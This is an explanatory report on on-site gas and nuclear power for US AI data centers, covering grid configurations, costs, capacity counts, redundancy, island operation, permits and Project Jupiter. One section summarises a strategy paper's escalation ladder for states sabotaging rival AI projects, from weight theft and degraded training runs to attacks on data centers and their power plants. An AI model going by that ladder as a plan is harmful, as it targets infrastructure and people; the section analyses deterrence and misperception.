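# On-site power for AI data centers and how rival states might read it

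## Why AI data centers build their own power and why rival states might care

On-site power is electricity that a data center gets from generators on its own land or right next door. An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, filled with specialized chips that run day and night. Some chips train new AI models, and others run finished models for customers, which the industry calls inference. The biggest campuses now planned will draw more than a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW). A little over 10 GW could power New York City on a hot summer day, according to *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026).

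Until recently, almost every data center bought its electricity from the public grid and kept generators and batteries for outages. That changed in 2024, when Elon Musk's company xAI trucked gas generators into Memphis to start up its Colossus data center. Developers across the United States have since begun building gas plants beside their data centers. Some have contracted for the output of neighboring nuclear plants, and some plan small modular reactors, which would produce up to about 300 MW each and be built largely in factories. Growing demand for electricity explains much of the hurry. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) projects that data centers will use 2,354 terawatt-hours a year by 2035, almost four times today's level and about 7% of the world's electricity.

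An on-site power plant that lets a data center open before the utility can connect it might also keep the data center running after someone cuts the connection. A rival government might therefore take an interest in what looks like ordinary industrial equipment.

### The meter and the four configurations

This kind of supply is usually called "behind the meter." The term refers to location, as Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) explain in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The meter measures electricity where the project's wires meet the grid's. Public power plants, pylons and substations are in front of it, and the data center's own switchgear, batteries and generators are behind it.

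They then sort sites by their type of grid connection. A grid-supplied site gets its power from the grid and uses on-site generators only as backup. A grid-parallel site can draw on local generators and the grid at the same time. An export-only site runs on its local plant, which may sell surplus power to the grid, but the site has no right to import power. An off-grid site has no working grid connection.

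The term "grid-parallel" covers a wide range of arrangements, which Holbrook and colleagues illustrate with a data center that has a 1,000 MW load. The figures for local generation and import limits in the first three rows below are theirs. The off-grid row and the last two columns come from simple arithmetic for the same data center.

| Configuration | Local generation | Import limit | Load it can serve if the grid fails | Load it can serve if the local plant fails |
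|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-led | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 250 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Plant-led, full import connection | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Plant-led, limited import connection | 1,200 MW | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 250 MW |
| Off-grid | 1,200 MW | none | 1,000 MW | none |

The fourth column assumes that the plant can hold its voltage and frequency steady after the site separates from the grid, which requires suitable controls and some spare capacity. If it can, the last three sites could all keep running through a grid failure, since each has a capacity ratio (installed on-site generation divided by peak load) of 1.2. If the plant itself breaks down or is attacked, the site with a 1,000 MW import limit can keep running at full load, the site with a 250 MW limit must shed three quarters of its load, and the off-grid site loses all power. A small import limit therefore reduces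 a site's day-to-day reliance on the grid but makes it more dependent on a single plant. The site with a large plant and a large grid connection is the hardest of the four to shut down.

Developers use "behind-the-meter," "off-grid," "islanded" and "co-located" almost interchangeably, though the terms mean different things. Strictly, island operation means running on local generation with no working connection to the grid, whether for an hour or permanently. Co-location means siting the data center next to a power plant that supplies it, which doesn't necessarily make it independent of the grid. For instance, an export-only data center may have no grid feeder of its own but still be electrically connected to the grid through the plant, so it shares the grid's frequency swings.

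A co-located plant can also be legally required to supply the grid instead of its data center in an emergency. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. They had approved two such arrangements by then. According to the state's grid operator, ERCOT, both require the data center to cut consumption or switch to backup power when ERCOT orders it, and the plant to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

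### Time, money and bridge power

Developers pay for their own plants mainly to save time. *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 study by Thomas for Cleanview, the data firm he runs, reports that a new grid connection in Virginia's "Data Center Alley" can take seven years. The utility AEP Ohio refused all new data center agreements from March 2023 to July 2025. In Texas, ERCOT's queue of large customers waiting to connect grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025. Musfika Mishi, an associate at the energy research firm BloombergNEF, also says speed is the biggest motive, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

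A place in the queue does not guarantee a date, either. *US Grid Constraints*, a second SemiAnalysis study (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), describes utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later push the date to 2029, often without paying a penalty. Transformers and high-voltage breakers are scarce. Utilities building new gas plants now wait three to four years for turbines, up from about 18 months historically.

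Estimates of what a year of delay costs vary widely. Thomas puts the revenue of an AI data center at $10–12 billion per gigawatt per year. He checks this against Microsoft's agreement to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW, or about $11.6 billion per gigawatt per year. Holbrook and colleagues write that a gigawatt devoted to inference can bring in $100 billion a year. Thomas's contract shows what a cloud company charges for the use of its chips, while the $100 billion SemiAnalysis figure is what a model developer might collect from its own customers in a very strong market. Both figures are revenue, not profit, because the chips still have to be paid for.

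On-site power makes financial sense under either revenue estimate. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for a gigawatt of off-grid computing costs about $5 billion. By their revenue figure, the plant pays for itself in about 20 days. By Thomas's, that takes five or six months, and a year of waiting still costs twice as much as the plant. Developers therefore have reason to order turbines even without a military or strategic purpose.

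AI companies have also lowered their standards for reliability, which makes a private plant cheaper. Data centers traditionally aimed for 99.999% uptime. A plant serving one customer needs so many spare machines to reach that level that it becomes very expensive. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's own AI data centers now aim for 99%, which permits more than three and a half days of downtime a year, and have no backup generators.

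Most of these plants begin as bridge power, on-site generation that a developer uses until the grid connection arrives and then often keeps as backup. xAI did this at its first Memphis site. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a Vantage data center in Virginia that has run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025, after the local utility said a grid connection was many years away. Vantage still plans to join the grid. Meta's 366 MW plant in El Paso will serve only Meta for its first five years and may then connect to the local utility's system.

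A minority of developers want a more permanent arrangement. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that they are trying to run large campuses mostly on their own power, but that local opposition and doubts about reliability are getting in the way. Meta has designed its Ohio campus never to connect to the regional grid, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that even temporary plants, once running, may stay in use for economic reasons well after a grid connection becomes available.

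### How much on-site power exists

Newsroom America reports that by the autumn of 2026, developers had announced more than 100 behind-the-meter gas plants at US data centers, with over 115 GW of capacity. The latest breakdown, from Cleanview, shows 4.9 GW in operation and 15.8 GW under construction. If the 115 GW includes both, construction has not begun on more than 80% of the announced capacity.

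These numbers have changed quickly, and not all of the change is new construction. Thomas's mid-2026 study found 59 data centers planning about 90 GW, of which about 2 GW was operating, 1.1 GW was under construction, 32 GW had permits and 53 GW had only been announced. xAI owned 1.5 GW of the operating capacity. Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico's power capacity* reported a Cleanview total of 97 GW in August. In October, Cleanview announced that operating capacity had nearly doubled since its mid-year study and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. That would put capacity under construction at about 4.4 GW, far below the 15.8 GW figure.

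A change of method probably accounts for part of the gap. Cleanview had by then replaced its periodic report with a live tracker that records the status of every generating unit. The mid-year study also used "under construction" in two senses, giving 1.1 GW in its status table and about 7.8 GW where it counted any campus where building work had started. Some plants also go unnoticed for a while. Cleanview's October post mentions one of the largest in the country, which had recently started up with almost no media attention.

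SemiAnalysis uses a narrower measure, binding orders for equipment to power AI data centers behind the meter. Holbrook and colleagues put these at 75 GW in September 2026, including about 20 GW ordered in the second quarter. Orders are better evidence than press releases because buyers have committed money, but they do not guarantee that a plant will be built. The same article describes a secondary market for turbines from failed projects. SemiAnalysis also expects about 3 GW of US computing capacity to run on behind-the-meter power by the end of 2026. That figure excludes cooling and spare generators, so it is compatible with Cleanview's higher figure for installed generation.

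BloombergNEF's count is the broadest. In March 2026 it counted 114 GW of planned on-site gas worldwide across 115 projects, almost 90% of them in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). By November the total had reached 181 GW, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). These are proposals, and some are very tentative. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* includes 50 GW of speculative projects with no timeline in its 124 GW of announced capacity. Day and Chediak write of "phantom projects" among the plants BloombergNEF tracks.

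All of these figures come from firms with a commercial interest in them. Cleanview and SemiAnalysis advertise data subscriptions in the same articles that describe the boom, and BloombergNEF reserves its full outlook for paying clients. Firms that sell such data benefit when the boom looks large and fast. Counts of operating plants are harder to inflate, and in the first half of 2026 they roughly agreed. BloombergNEF counted 2 GW worldwide in March, Cleanview counted 2 GW in the United States by mid-year, and S&P Global reported in March that six data centers were using about 1 GW. Cleanview also checks its list against air permits and satellite images. The useful figure for a government assessing which AI sites could run without the grid today is the roughly 5 GW in operation, though even that includes plants too small to power their whole campus.

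### Why a rival state might care

The strategic argument comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who headed the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state might reach superintelligence through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces better AI systems. If that went fast enough, the state could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, overturning the nuclear balance and leaving its rivals at its mercy.

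If a state builds a superintelligence and controls it, it can dominate its rivals, and if it loses control, the AI threatens everyone's survival. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a superpower would therefore sabotage a rival's project before it finished, and that because each state expects this of the others, none dares to try. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Critics dispute both the nuclear analogy and how easy the sabotage would be.

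MAIM is meant to deter a breakout, a dash to a decisive AI advantage before rivals can stop it. The term comes from nuclear nonproliferation, where it refers to a state's sprint to produce enough fissile material for a bomb. For AI, the decisive advantage is the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, or a lead big enough to secure one. A breakout needs chips and researchers, but it also needs training to continue while other states try to stop it, and on-site power matters for that last requirement.

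Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that includes attacks on power plants. It begins with espionage against AI developers. Covert sabotage comes next, through stealing model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model), quietly degrading training runs, or making chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on data centers "or corresponding power plants," and then physical attacks on the same kinds of target. The top rung is broader hostilities, such as strikes on many data centers at once or threats to assets unrelated to AI. A rival that expects to use the middle rungs therefore has a direct interest in how a training site gets its electricity and what the site would do without it.

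MAIM also depends on what rivals believe, so a misreading could do harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state can expect to lose its AI project if any rival judges the risk unacceptable, whether or not that judgment is right. The paper compares hardened data centers to the missile defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972, because each saw that a side with such defenses could be tempted to strike first. It argues that burying a large data center would be ruinously expensive and take three to five times as long as usual construction. Even so, it warns that "rumors alone can spark fears" of a rival's bid for dominance, and it recommends formal understandings against fortification.

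That passage is about armor and burial, and there are reasons for and against extending it to generators. A gas plant doesn't protect anything from a missile, and it adds a target. But it removes one way of stopping a training run, and gas plants, unlike buried bunkers, are already being built by the dozen. The same paper also advises states to put large data centers in remote places, so that an attack would spare cities. Much of the on-site gas generation is being built in such places. Day and Chediak describe an 8,000-acre Amazon site in Pecos County, Texas, and a Microsoft campus about 30 miles to the west. The gas plants at the two sites could together generate more than 10 GW. A government that followed the siting advice might end up with the kind of self-powered campus that worries its rivals.

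So a foreign analyst looking at such a campus could conclude either that a company wanted electricity sooner than the utility could deliver it, or that someone has prepared the site to keep training if an adversary cuts it off from the grid. The economics support the first explanation. It also fits the many projects that have no customer yet, which makes them unlikely to be secret training programs. One example is the 4.5 GW Homer City plant in Pennsylvania, which had no anchor tenant when Thomas published his study.

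Some ordinary commercial behavior can look like an effort to make a campus hard to switch off. A Texas law of June 2025, for example, lets ERCOT disconnect customers above 75 MW when the grid is under stress, so a developer there has a peaceful reason to prepare for a cutoff. A developer may also build a bridge plant purely to save time, then keep it as backup when the utility's line arrives. The campus then has both a large plant and a large grid connection, the combination that makes it hardest to switch off.

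## On-site gas power: machines, spare capacity and fuel supply

A company that wants gas power beside its data center can choose among five kinds of machine. The choice affects how many spare units the site needs, how much gas it burns and how soon it can open. It also affects what a foreign analyst would see in satellite photographs. A plant with a normal number of spare units can look much too big for the data center it powers.

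### The machines

An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine fixed to the ground with a generator on its shaft. An industrial turbine works the same way, but its makers design it for stationary use, with lower temperatures and simpler parts. Reciprocating engines use pistons, as car engines do, but an 11 MW model can be more than 45 feet long. Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without a flame. A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to boil water and runs a second turbine on the steam.

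Most of the figures below come from an earlier SemiAnalysis study that compared these machines, *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). The range of engine sizes and the wait for large turbines come from Holbrook and colleagues, who wrote nine months later.

| Machine | Size of one unit | Cold start to full output | Share of fuel energy turned into electricity | Wait |
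|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 5–10 minutes | about 33–40% | 18–36 months |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | about 20 minutes | usually a little lower than aeroderivatives | 12–36 months |
| Reciprocating engine | 0.5–20 MW | about 10 minutes | about 40% | 15–24 months |
| Fuel cell | 0.325 MW | unpublished | about 49–57% | weeks to install once delivered |
| Large combined-cycle plant | up to 1 GW or more | 30 minutes or more | over 60% | turbines after 2030, then about two years to build |

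Some figures in the fuel column are calculated. Pandey and colleagues put the efficiency of the largest combined-cycle plants at over 60% and estimate that these are 50–80% more efficient than a turbine without the steam stage, so the simpler turbine is roughly 33–40% efficient. For engines, Holbrook and colleagues describe a gas contract in which 150 million cubic feet a day is enough for about 750 MW. At that rate, a gigawatt of engines burns about 200 million cubic feet a day.

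Some engines start much faster than the table suggests. Thomas reports that two Caterpillar models go from zero to full load in about seven seconds and can start without outside electricity (black start). Bloom Energy, the main fuel cell supplier, does not advertise how quickly its units change output, and Pandey and colleagues infer that they are too slow for emergency backup. Fuel cells also cost $3,000–4,000 per kilowatt, about twice as much as turbines or engines.

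Developers often buy whatever equipment they can get. Pandey and colleagues observe that the supplier that can still take orders and offer a credible delivery date tends to win, almost regardless of the machine's other qualities. Most early orders were for turbines, but developers were competing with utilities for them and the factories sold out. Orders then moved toward engines, which utilities want less. Meta's Socrates South plant in Ohio, built by the pipeline company Williams, combines three models of turbine with a fleet of small engines. A site's choice of equipment therefore mostly reflects what was available, not a strategic purpose.

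### Why a plant without a grid needs spare units

Pandey and colleagues put the average availability of the US grid over the last ten years at 99.93%, or about six hours of outage a year. It reaches that level because thousands of generators back one another up. An off-grid plant has only its own machines, all of which need servicing and sometimes break down.

Vendors therefore recommend at least an "N+1" design, in which the plant can lose one unit and still carry the full load. A more cautious "N+1+1" design adds another unit, so the plant keeps that protection while one unit is out for maintenance. At a large plant, each "1" may stand for a block of several machines.

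Pandey and colleagues give the example of a data center that needs 200 MW, including cooling. Nineteen 11 MW engines would just cover this, with a combined output of 209 MW. The example has 26 engines, or 286 MW, for a capacity ratio of 1.43. Normally 23 of them share the load at about 80% of their maximum output, and the other three are available for standby or maintenance. If one running engine fails, the remaining 22 rise to a little over 82%.

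Seven engines more than the minimum may sound extravagant. But suppose that each engine is available 95% of the time and that engines fail independently of one another. The chance that at least 19 are working at a given moment depends on how many the site owns:

| Engines installed | Total capacity | Chance that at least 19 are available |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 209 MW | 38% |
| 21 | 231 MW | 92% |
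| 24 | 264 MW | 99.9% |
| 26 | 286 MW | 99.997% |

On these assumptions, a site needs about 24 engines to match the grid. The 95% figure is only illustrative, and it is generous to assume that engines fail independently. A drop in gas pressure or a control system fault can stop every engine at once, and spare engines would not help.

Larger machines usually need a larger surplus. Nine 30 MW aeroderivative turbines, totaling 270 MW, can serve the same 200 MW load, but turbines lose output in hot weather, so a site in the American Southwest may need ten or eleven. That raises the ratio of installed capacity to load to 1.5 or 1.65. The surplus is greatest with the biggest turbines, which produce about 400 MW each. A campus that needs 1,000 MW must run three of them, so an N+1+1 design would have five, or 2,000 MW, twice the load.

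### The Shackelford County surplus

The developer Vantage is building a campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. The campus's computers will draw 1.4 GW. VoltaGrid, a company that installs and runs private power plants, agreed to supply 2.3 GW of gas engines, or 1.64 times that draw. A quick comparison of the two figures is misleading because it makes the extra 900 MW look like an unexplained surplus.

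Most of that surplus disappears once cooling is included, because the 1.4 GW covers only the computing equipment. Pandey and colleagues estimate that cooling and other overhead add 40–50% at peak, as is typical for grid-connected sites in Texas. That brings total peak load to 1.96–2.1 GW and leaves 0.2–0.34 GW as redundancy. The true ratio of capacity to peak load is about 1.10–1.17, lower than in the 200 MW example.

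The planned plant has grown since then. Thomas counted 620 engines with 2.58 GW of capacity in mid-2026, while Holbrook and colleagues still put the computing load at 1.4 GW. If the cooling estimate holds, the capacity ratio is now between 1.23 and 1.32. Other plants and designs fall in a similar range:

| Plant or design | Load served | Installed generation | Capacity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example with 11 MW engines | 200 MW | 286 MW | 1.43 |
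| Example with 30 MW turbines | 200 MW | 270 MW | 1.35 |
| Meta's Socrates South | 200 MW | 306 MW | 1.53 |
| Shackelford County, first figure | 1,960–2,100 MW | 2,300 MW | 1.10–1.17 |
| Shackelford County, mid-2026 figure | 1,960–2,100 MW | 2,580 MW | 1.23–1.32 |
| Nebius fuel cells | about 250 MW guaranteed | 328 MW | 1.31 |

A ratio of up to about 1.5 is therefore weak evidence of anything except a wish for reliable power. An analyst will overstate the surplus by using the computing load, which is often the figure companies announce, instead of the total load.

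Spare capacity bought for ordinary engineering reasons could still keep a data center running in a crisis. Cooling needs less power on a mild day, so the Shackelford plant could lose several hundred megawatts of engines in spring and still run every computer.

### Running as an island

An off-grid plant also has to keep its voltage and frequency steady from one fraction of a second to the next. This is hard with AI training because thousands of chips calculate in step, pause together to exchange results and start again. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review of data center power engineering, describes the resulting changes in power demand as rapid and correlated.

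xAI ran into the problem at Colossus 1, where the first cluster of chips was running by early September 2024, about three months after the gas generators began to arrive. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the chips' demand then jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second. Fluctuations like these can make the shaft between a turbine and its generator twist back and forth at its natural frequency, which wears it out early.

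Grid operators would not normally allow such swings from a customer. Song and colleagues report that Alberta's operator lets large loads change by at most 10 MW a minute and Denmark's by at most 60 MW. A 10 MW jump in a quarter of a second is a rate of 2,400 MW a minute, 40 times the Danish limit.

A big grid absorbs sudden changes because of its inertia, the energy stored in thousands of heavy spinning generators. The same jump in load affects a small island far more. Just after the jump, the frequency changes at a rate of roughly

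f × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the change in load, S is the capacity of the spinning machines, and H is the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply full output. Take an island with 250 MW of machines and an H of three seconds. A sudden 20 MW increase in load makes its 60 Hz frequency fall at 0.8 Hz per second until the controls respond. In a grid with 400,000 MW of similar machines, the fall would be 0.0005 Hz per second. Breakers can trip if the frequency drifts too far, and the whole site may then go dark.

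Developers add equipment to make up for the lack of a grid connection. Flywheels can supply or absorb power for 5–30 seconds. Synchronous condensers, which are generators spinning without a fuel supply, steady the voltage and add a few seconds of inertia. Batteries respond within milliseconds and can supply power for much longer. At Colossus 1, xAI first installed 150 MW of Tesla's Megapack batteries. Thomas reports that 324 MW was in place by May 2025 and estimates that xAI is aiming for about 1 GW.

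Short circuits are a separate problem. Breakers detect a short circuit by the surge of current it draws. Engines and turbines can supply five to ten times their normal current to a fault, according to Holbrook and colleagues, but the electronics in batteries and fuel cells limit them to about 1.2–2 times. If a site running without the grid relies only on batteries or fuel cells, its breakers may fail to cut off a short circuit, so it may be unable to run alone even with enough generating capacity.

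Batteries at these sites typically store enough for only two to four hours. Williams plans 339 MW of batteries with 678 MWh of storage for Meta's 350 MW plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, or two hours at full output. That is enough to smooth training loads and cover a turbine failure while another machine starts. A large battery installation beside a gas plant is therefore more likely meant to keep power stable than to supply the site through a long siege.

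### What the plant still needs from outside

A site that has left the electricity grid usually depends on a gas pipeline instead, so the terms of its gas contract are important. Under a firm contract, the pipeline company may not interrupt an agreed daily volume in normal conditions. The contract also specifies where the gas enters and leaves the pipeline and sometimes a minimum pressure. Under an interruptible contract, the company can cut the customer off when supplies are tight. Some sites add a second pipeline, tanks of liquefied gas or machines that can also burn another fuel.

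The capacity in a plant's permit application can be a poor guide to its gas supply. Holbrook and colleagues found that the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas had a pending air permit application for 5,230 MW of generation but a gas contract for only about 750 MW. The developer may plan to buy more gas, or may have applied for a large permit in case it needs one later.

Machines also wear out, so a site can't keep its plant running for years without technicians and a steady supply of parts. Minor servicing every 2,000 hours would mean more than 2,000 jobs a year for a fleet of 500 engines, or about 40 a week. Caterpillar's engines need a partial overhaul after about 20,000 hours and a major one at 80,000. Fuel cell stacks need replacing after five or six years, according to Pandey and colleagues.

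Some of those parts depend on China. Pandey and colleagues note that turbine blades contain yttrium, which China has put under export controls. Bloom Energy has claimed that its fuel cells have no critical mineral dependence on China, but an investor lawsuit filed in July 2026 accuses the company of concealing its reliance on Chinese scandium, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). A Chinese analyst might reasonably see an American gas plant as dependent on Chinese exports over several years, though a short crisis would end before that mattered.

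Finally, the plant needs air permits. US requirements depend on a plant's "potential to emit", the pollution it would produce by running at full output all year. Most gas plants that could emit at least 250 tons a year of any one pollutant face a federal "major source" review, which includes air modeling and public comment and can add years. Plants that could emit at least 100 tons need a federal operating permit. The limits are lower in places with polluted air.

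A large campus reaches these limits quickly. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a well-controlled plant emitting 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour would reach 250 tons a year at about 259 MW. Developers can stay under the limit by accepting an enforceable cap on fuel or running hours, which makes the plant a "synthetic minor" source under the rules. The plant then has more machines than it is allowed to run at full output.

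Location also affects how long this takes. xAI put the power plant for its second Memphis data center just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where officials let turbines run for up to 12 months as temporary units without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that decision in federal court. In March 2026 Mississippi approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 GW. Even a state that favors data centers can change its policy. Texas regulators stopped approving data center permits for part of the autumn of 2026 on the governor's orders. They have resumed, but the incoming governor has promised a moratorium, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

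### Project Jupiter

Permits and pipelines can change the design of a power plant, as they did at Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI near Santa Teresa, New Mexico. In November 2025 the developers applied for air permits for two separate gas plants, each with an emissions cap just under the 250-ton threshold. The western plant would have had 54 turbines and about 1,677 MW of capacity. The eastern plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developers asked for a cap of 248.9 tons.

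New Mexico's Environment Department decided it could not enforce limits so close to the threshold. The developers lowered both caps to 245 tons, and the department accepted the applications as complete. After receiving more than 7,000 public comments, the state decided to hold a hearing. On April 27, 2026, the developers withdrew both applications and announced they would use up to 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells instead. The new design would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about 92% less than the turbines.

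The fuel cells still need gas. The Green Chile pipeline was due to open on August 15, 2026, but its route crossed state land. In July, New Mexico's land commissioner refused permission for the second time, citing environmental concerns and the small revenue (D'Ammassa 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). The pipeline company moved the opening to February 1, 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and full power in mid-2028. In October, the state's attorney general told federal regulators that their review of the pipeline was inadequate, while a dozen other states urged them to approve it faster.

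Oracle has considered trucking natural gas to Project Jupiter, according to Gentin's *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (2026). It has already trucked gas to a site near Salt Lake City for more than a year, at about four times the price of pipeline gas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. Running 1,600 MW of fuel cells would take about 240 million cubic feet of gas a day, so trucks seem more likely to help start the campus than to supply all its gas.

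The air permit has stalled as well. New Mexico's Supreme Court paused the case in August 2026 and lifted the pause in September. In October Oracle changed the design again and promised to cut annual greenhouse gas emissions from about 8.8 million tons to 5.7 million, as KANW's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported. The state and the developers then asked to cancel a December 7 hearing without proposing a new date. That probably leaves the decision to the next governor, Deb Haaland, who plans to pause large data center projects on her first day in office, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026).

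Critics have noticed the large surplus in the October design. Bloom says only 1,600 MW of the 2,462 MW allocated to the site will be used, which leaves 862 MW, a capacity ratio of 1.54. Spare fuel cells for reliability explain part of the surplus. At the Nebius contract's ratio of 1.31, Jupiter would need about 2,100 MW, which leaves roughly 360 MW unexplained.

The permit fight over air quality is the most likely source of the rest of the spare capacity. The promised emissions cut is 35%, the same percentage by which 1,600 MW falls below 2,462 MW. Oracle appears to have reduced its emissions on paper mainly by agreeing to run the same plant at a lower output. An outsider could learn this only from the permit file. Local critics find the spare capacity suspicious, and a foreign government could easily draw a darker conclusion from it.

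In October Oracle proposed connecting the campus to the local utility, El Paso Electric, for construction, equipment testing and emergency backup. Some county commissioners were annoyed because the developers had promised a separate power source. The commission was due to vote on the connection on December 8, according to KRWG's *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (2026). As of October, the data center buildings were nearly finished but had no power, and construction of the fuel cell plant had not begun.

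If the plant goes ahead, keeping it stable will be another test. Fuel cells need supercapacitors, devices that release stored energy very quickly, to follow sudden changes in load. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the original 2.45 GW design would need about 1.6 GW of them, compared with 58 MW in the largest existing example. Bloom maintains that its systems need no extra equipment to handle load swings.

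### Reliability so far

Few large sites have run on their own power for long, and their operators publish little about how well this has worked. In July 2026, a relatively small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours, according to Axios, which did not name the site or give a cause. The data center switched to diesel generators, and neighbors complained of noise and burning lungs. If all its turbines failed together, the cause was probably something they shared, such as the fuel supply or the controls.

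One day without the main plant is about four times the downtime that the average US grid customer has in a year. But the diesel generators carried the load, so the data center may have had no downtime. Sites without diesel are more exposed. Pandey and colleagues report that xAI in Memphis and Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, saved money by leaving out diesel backup while they waited for grid power.

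Axios reported that the Abilene campus went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. The report does not separate the two causes, so it isn't clear how much the on-site turbines contributed. A grid-connected campus can also lose its cooling.

There is at least one published measure of availability, from a much smaller site. Crusoe and Redwood Materials run a data center in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that the data center was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, which means it was unavailable for about 40 hours. Crusoe has an interest in a good result, and a 12 MW solar site is weak evidence of how reliable a gigawatt of gas engines would be.

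Developers seem to expect modest reliability from off-grid plants. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects whose developers plan for 99% or 99.9% availability on their own power and count on a later grid connection to cut downtime tenfold. Training can tolerate outages better than serving customers can, because a training run periodically saves its progress and can resume from there.

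## Co-located nuclear plants and planned small modular reactors

The large reactors now running in the United States depend on the public grid for their own safety, and most of the nuclear deals that AI companies have announced deliver power over that grid. A nuclear plant beside a data center still looks much more independent than a gas plant, because a reactor carries a year or more of fuel in its core, while a gas plant stops soon after its pipeline supply is cut off.

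### Contracts, cables and new reactors

"Nuclear-powered data center" can describe several arrangements. A company may buy a reactor's output under contract while its data centers keep drawing electricity from the public grid. It may run cables from an existing plant to its data center next door. Or it may order a new reactor for its own site.

Microsoft's deal for the Crane Clean Energy Center in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, is a contract for grid power. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* reports that Microsoft will be the main customer of the 835 MW reactor, which closed in 2019, for 20 years. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has let the owner, Constellation, transfer 760 MW of grid capacity rights to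 Crane from a plant in Philadelphia. Crane would have little need for those rights if it supplied Microsoft directly.

Crane isn't running yet. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, and the Department of Energy finished their environmental review in September 2026 (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). The NRC still had to approve fuel loading. Constellation hopes to produce power before the end of 2027 (Acharya, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026).

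Google has made the same kind of purchase on a larger scale. In October 2026 it agreed to buy 890 MW that Constellation will add by upgrading 11 existing reactors, with the first deliveries in 2028 (Krishnan, 2026, *Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid*). A separate agreement covers 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants. Google is also the partner in reopening Iowa's 615 MW Duane Arnold reactor, which should return in 2029. None of these contracts would keep a Google data center running if its local grid failed.

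Amazon bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and first sought to power it directly from the reactors, but regulators did not approve the deal, as ServerNews' *Амazон захотела пристроить крупный ЦОД к АЭС Comanche Peak в Техасе* recounts. In November 2024, FERC rejected a plan to raise the plant's direct supply from 300 MW to 480 MW. In June 2025, Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, announced a new agreement for up to 1,920 MW that moves the supply to the grid side of the meter, although the data center still stands next to the plant.

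Vistra owns Comanche Peak, a 2,400 MW nuclear plant southwest of Fort Worth. In 2025 it agreed to sell 1,200 MW of the plant's output for 20 years, starting in 2027 and reaching the full amount by 2032, according to Energy Central's *Vistra announces Comanche deal, plan to add 860 MW of natural gas*. *Vistra supports Texas data center pause, execs say* (DiGangi, 2026) names Amazon as the buyer. Amazon now wants to take this power behind the meter, and Texas regulators have until December 12, 2026 to decide, according to Energy News Beat's *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter*. ServerNews describes a plan for up to 18 two-story buildings on about 435 acres of Vistra's land.

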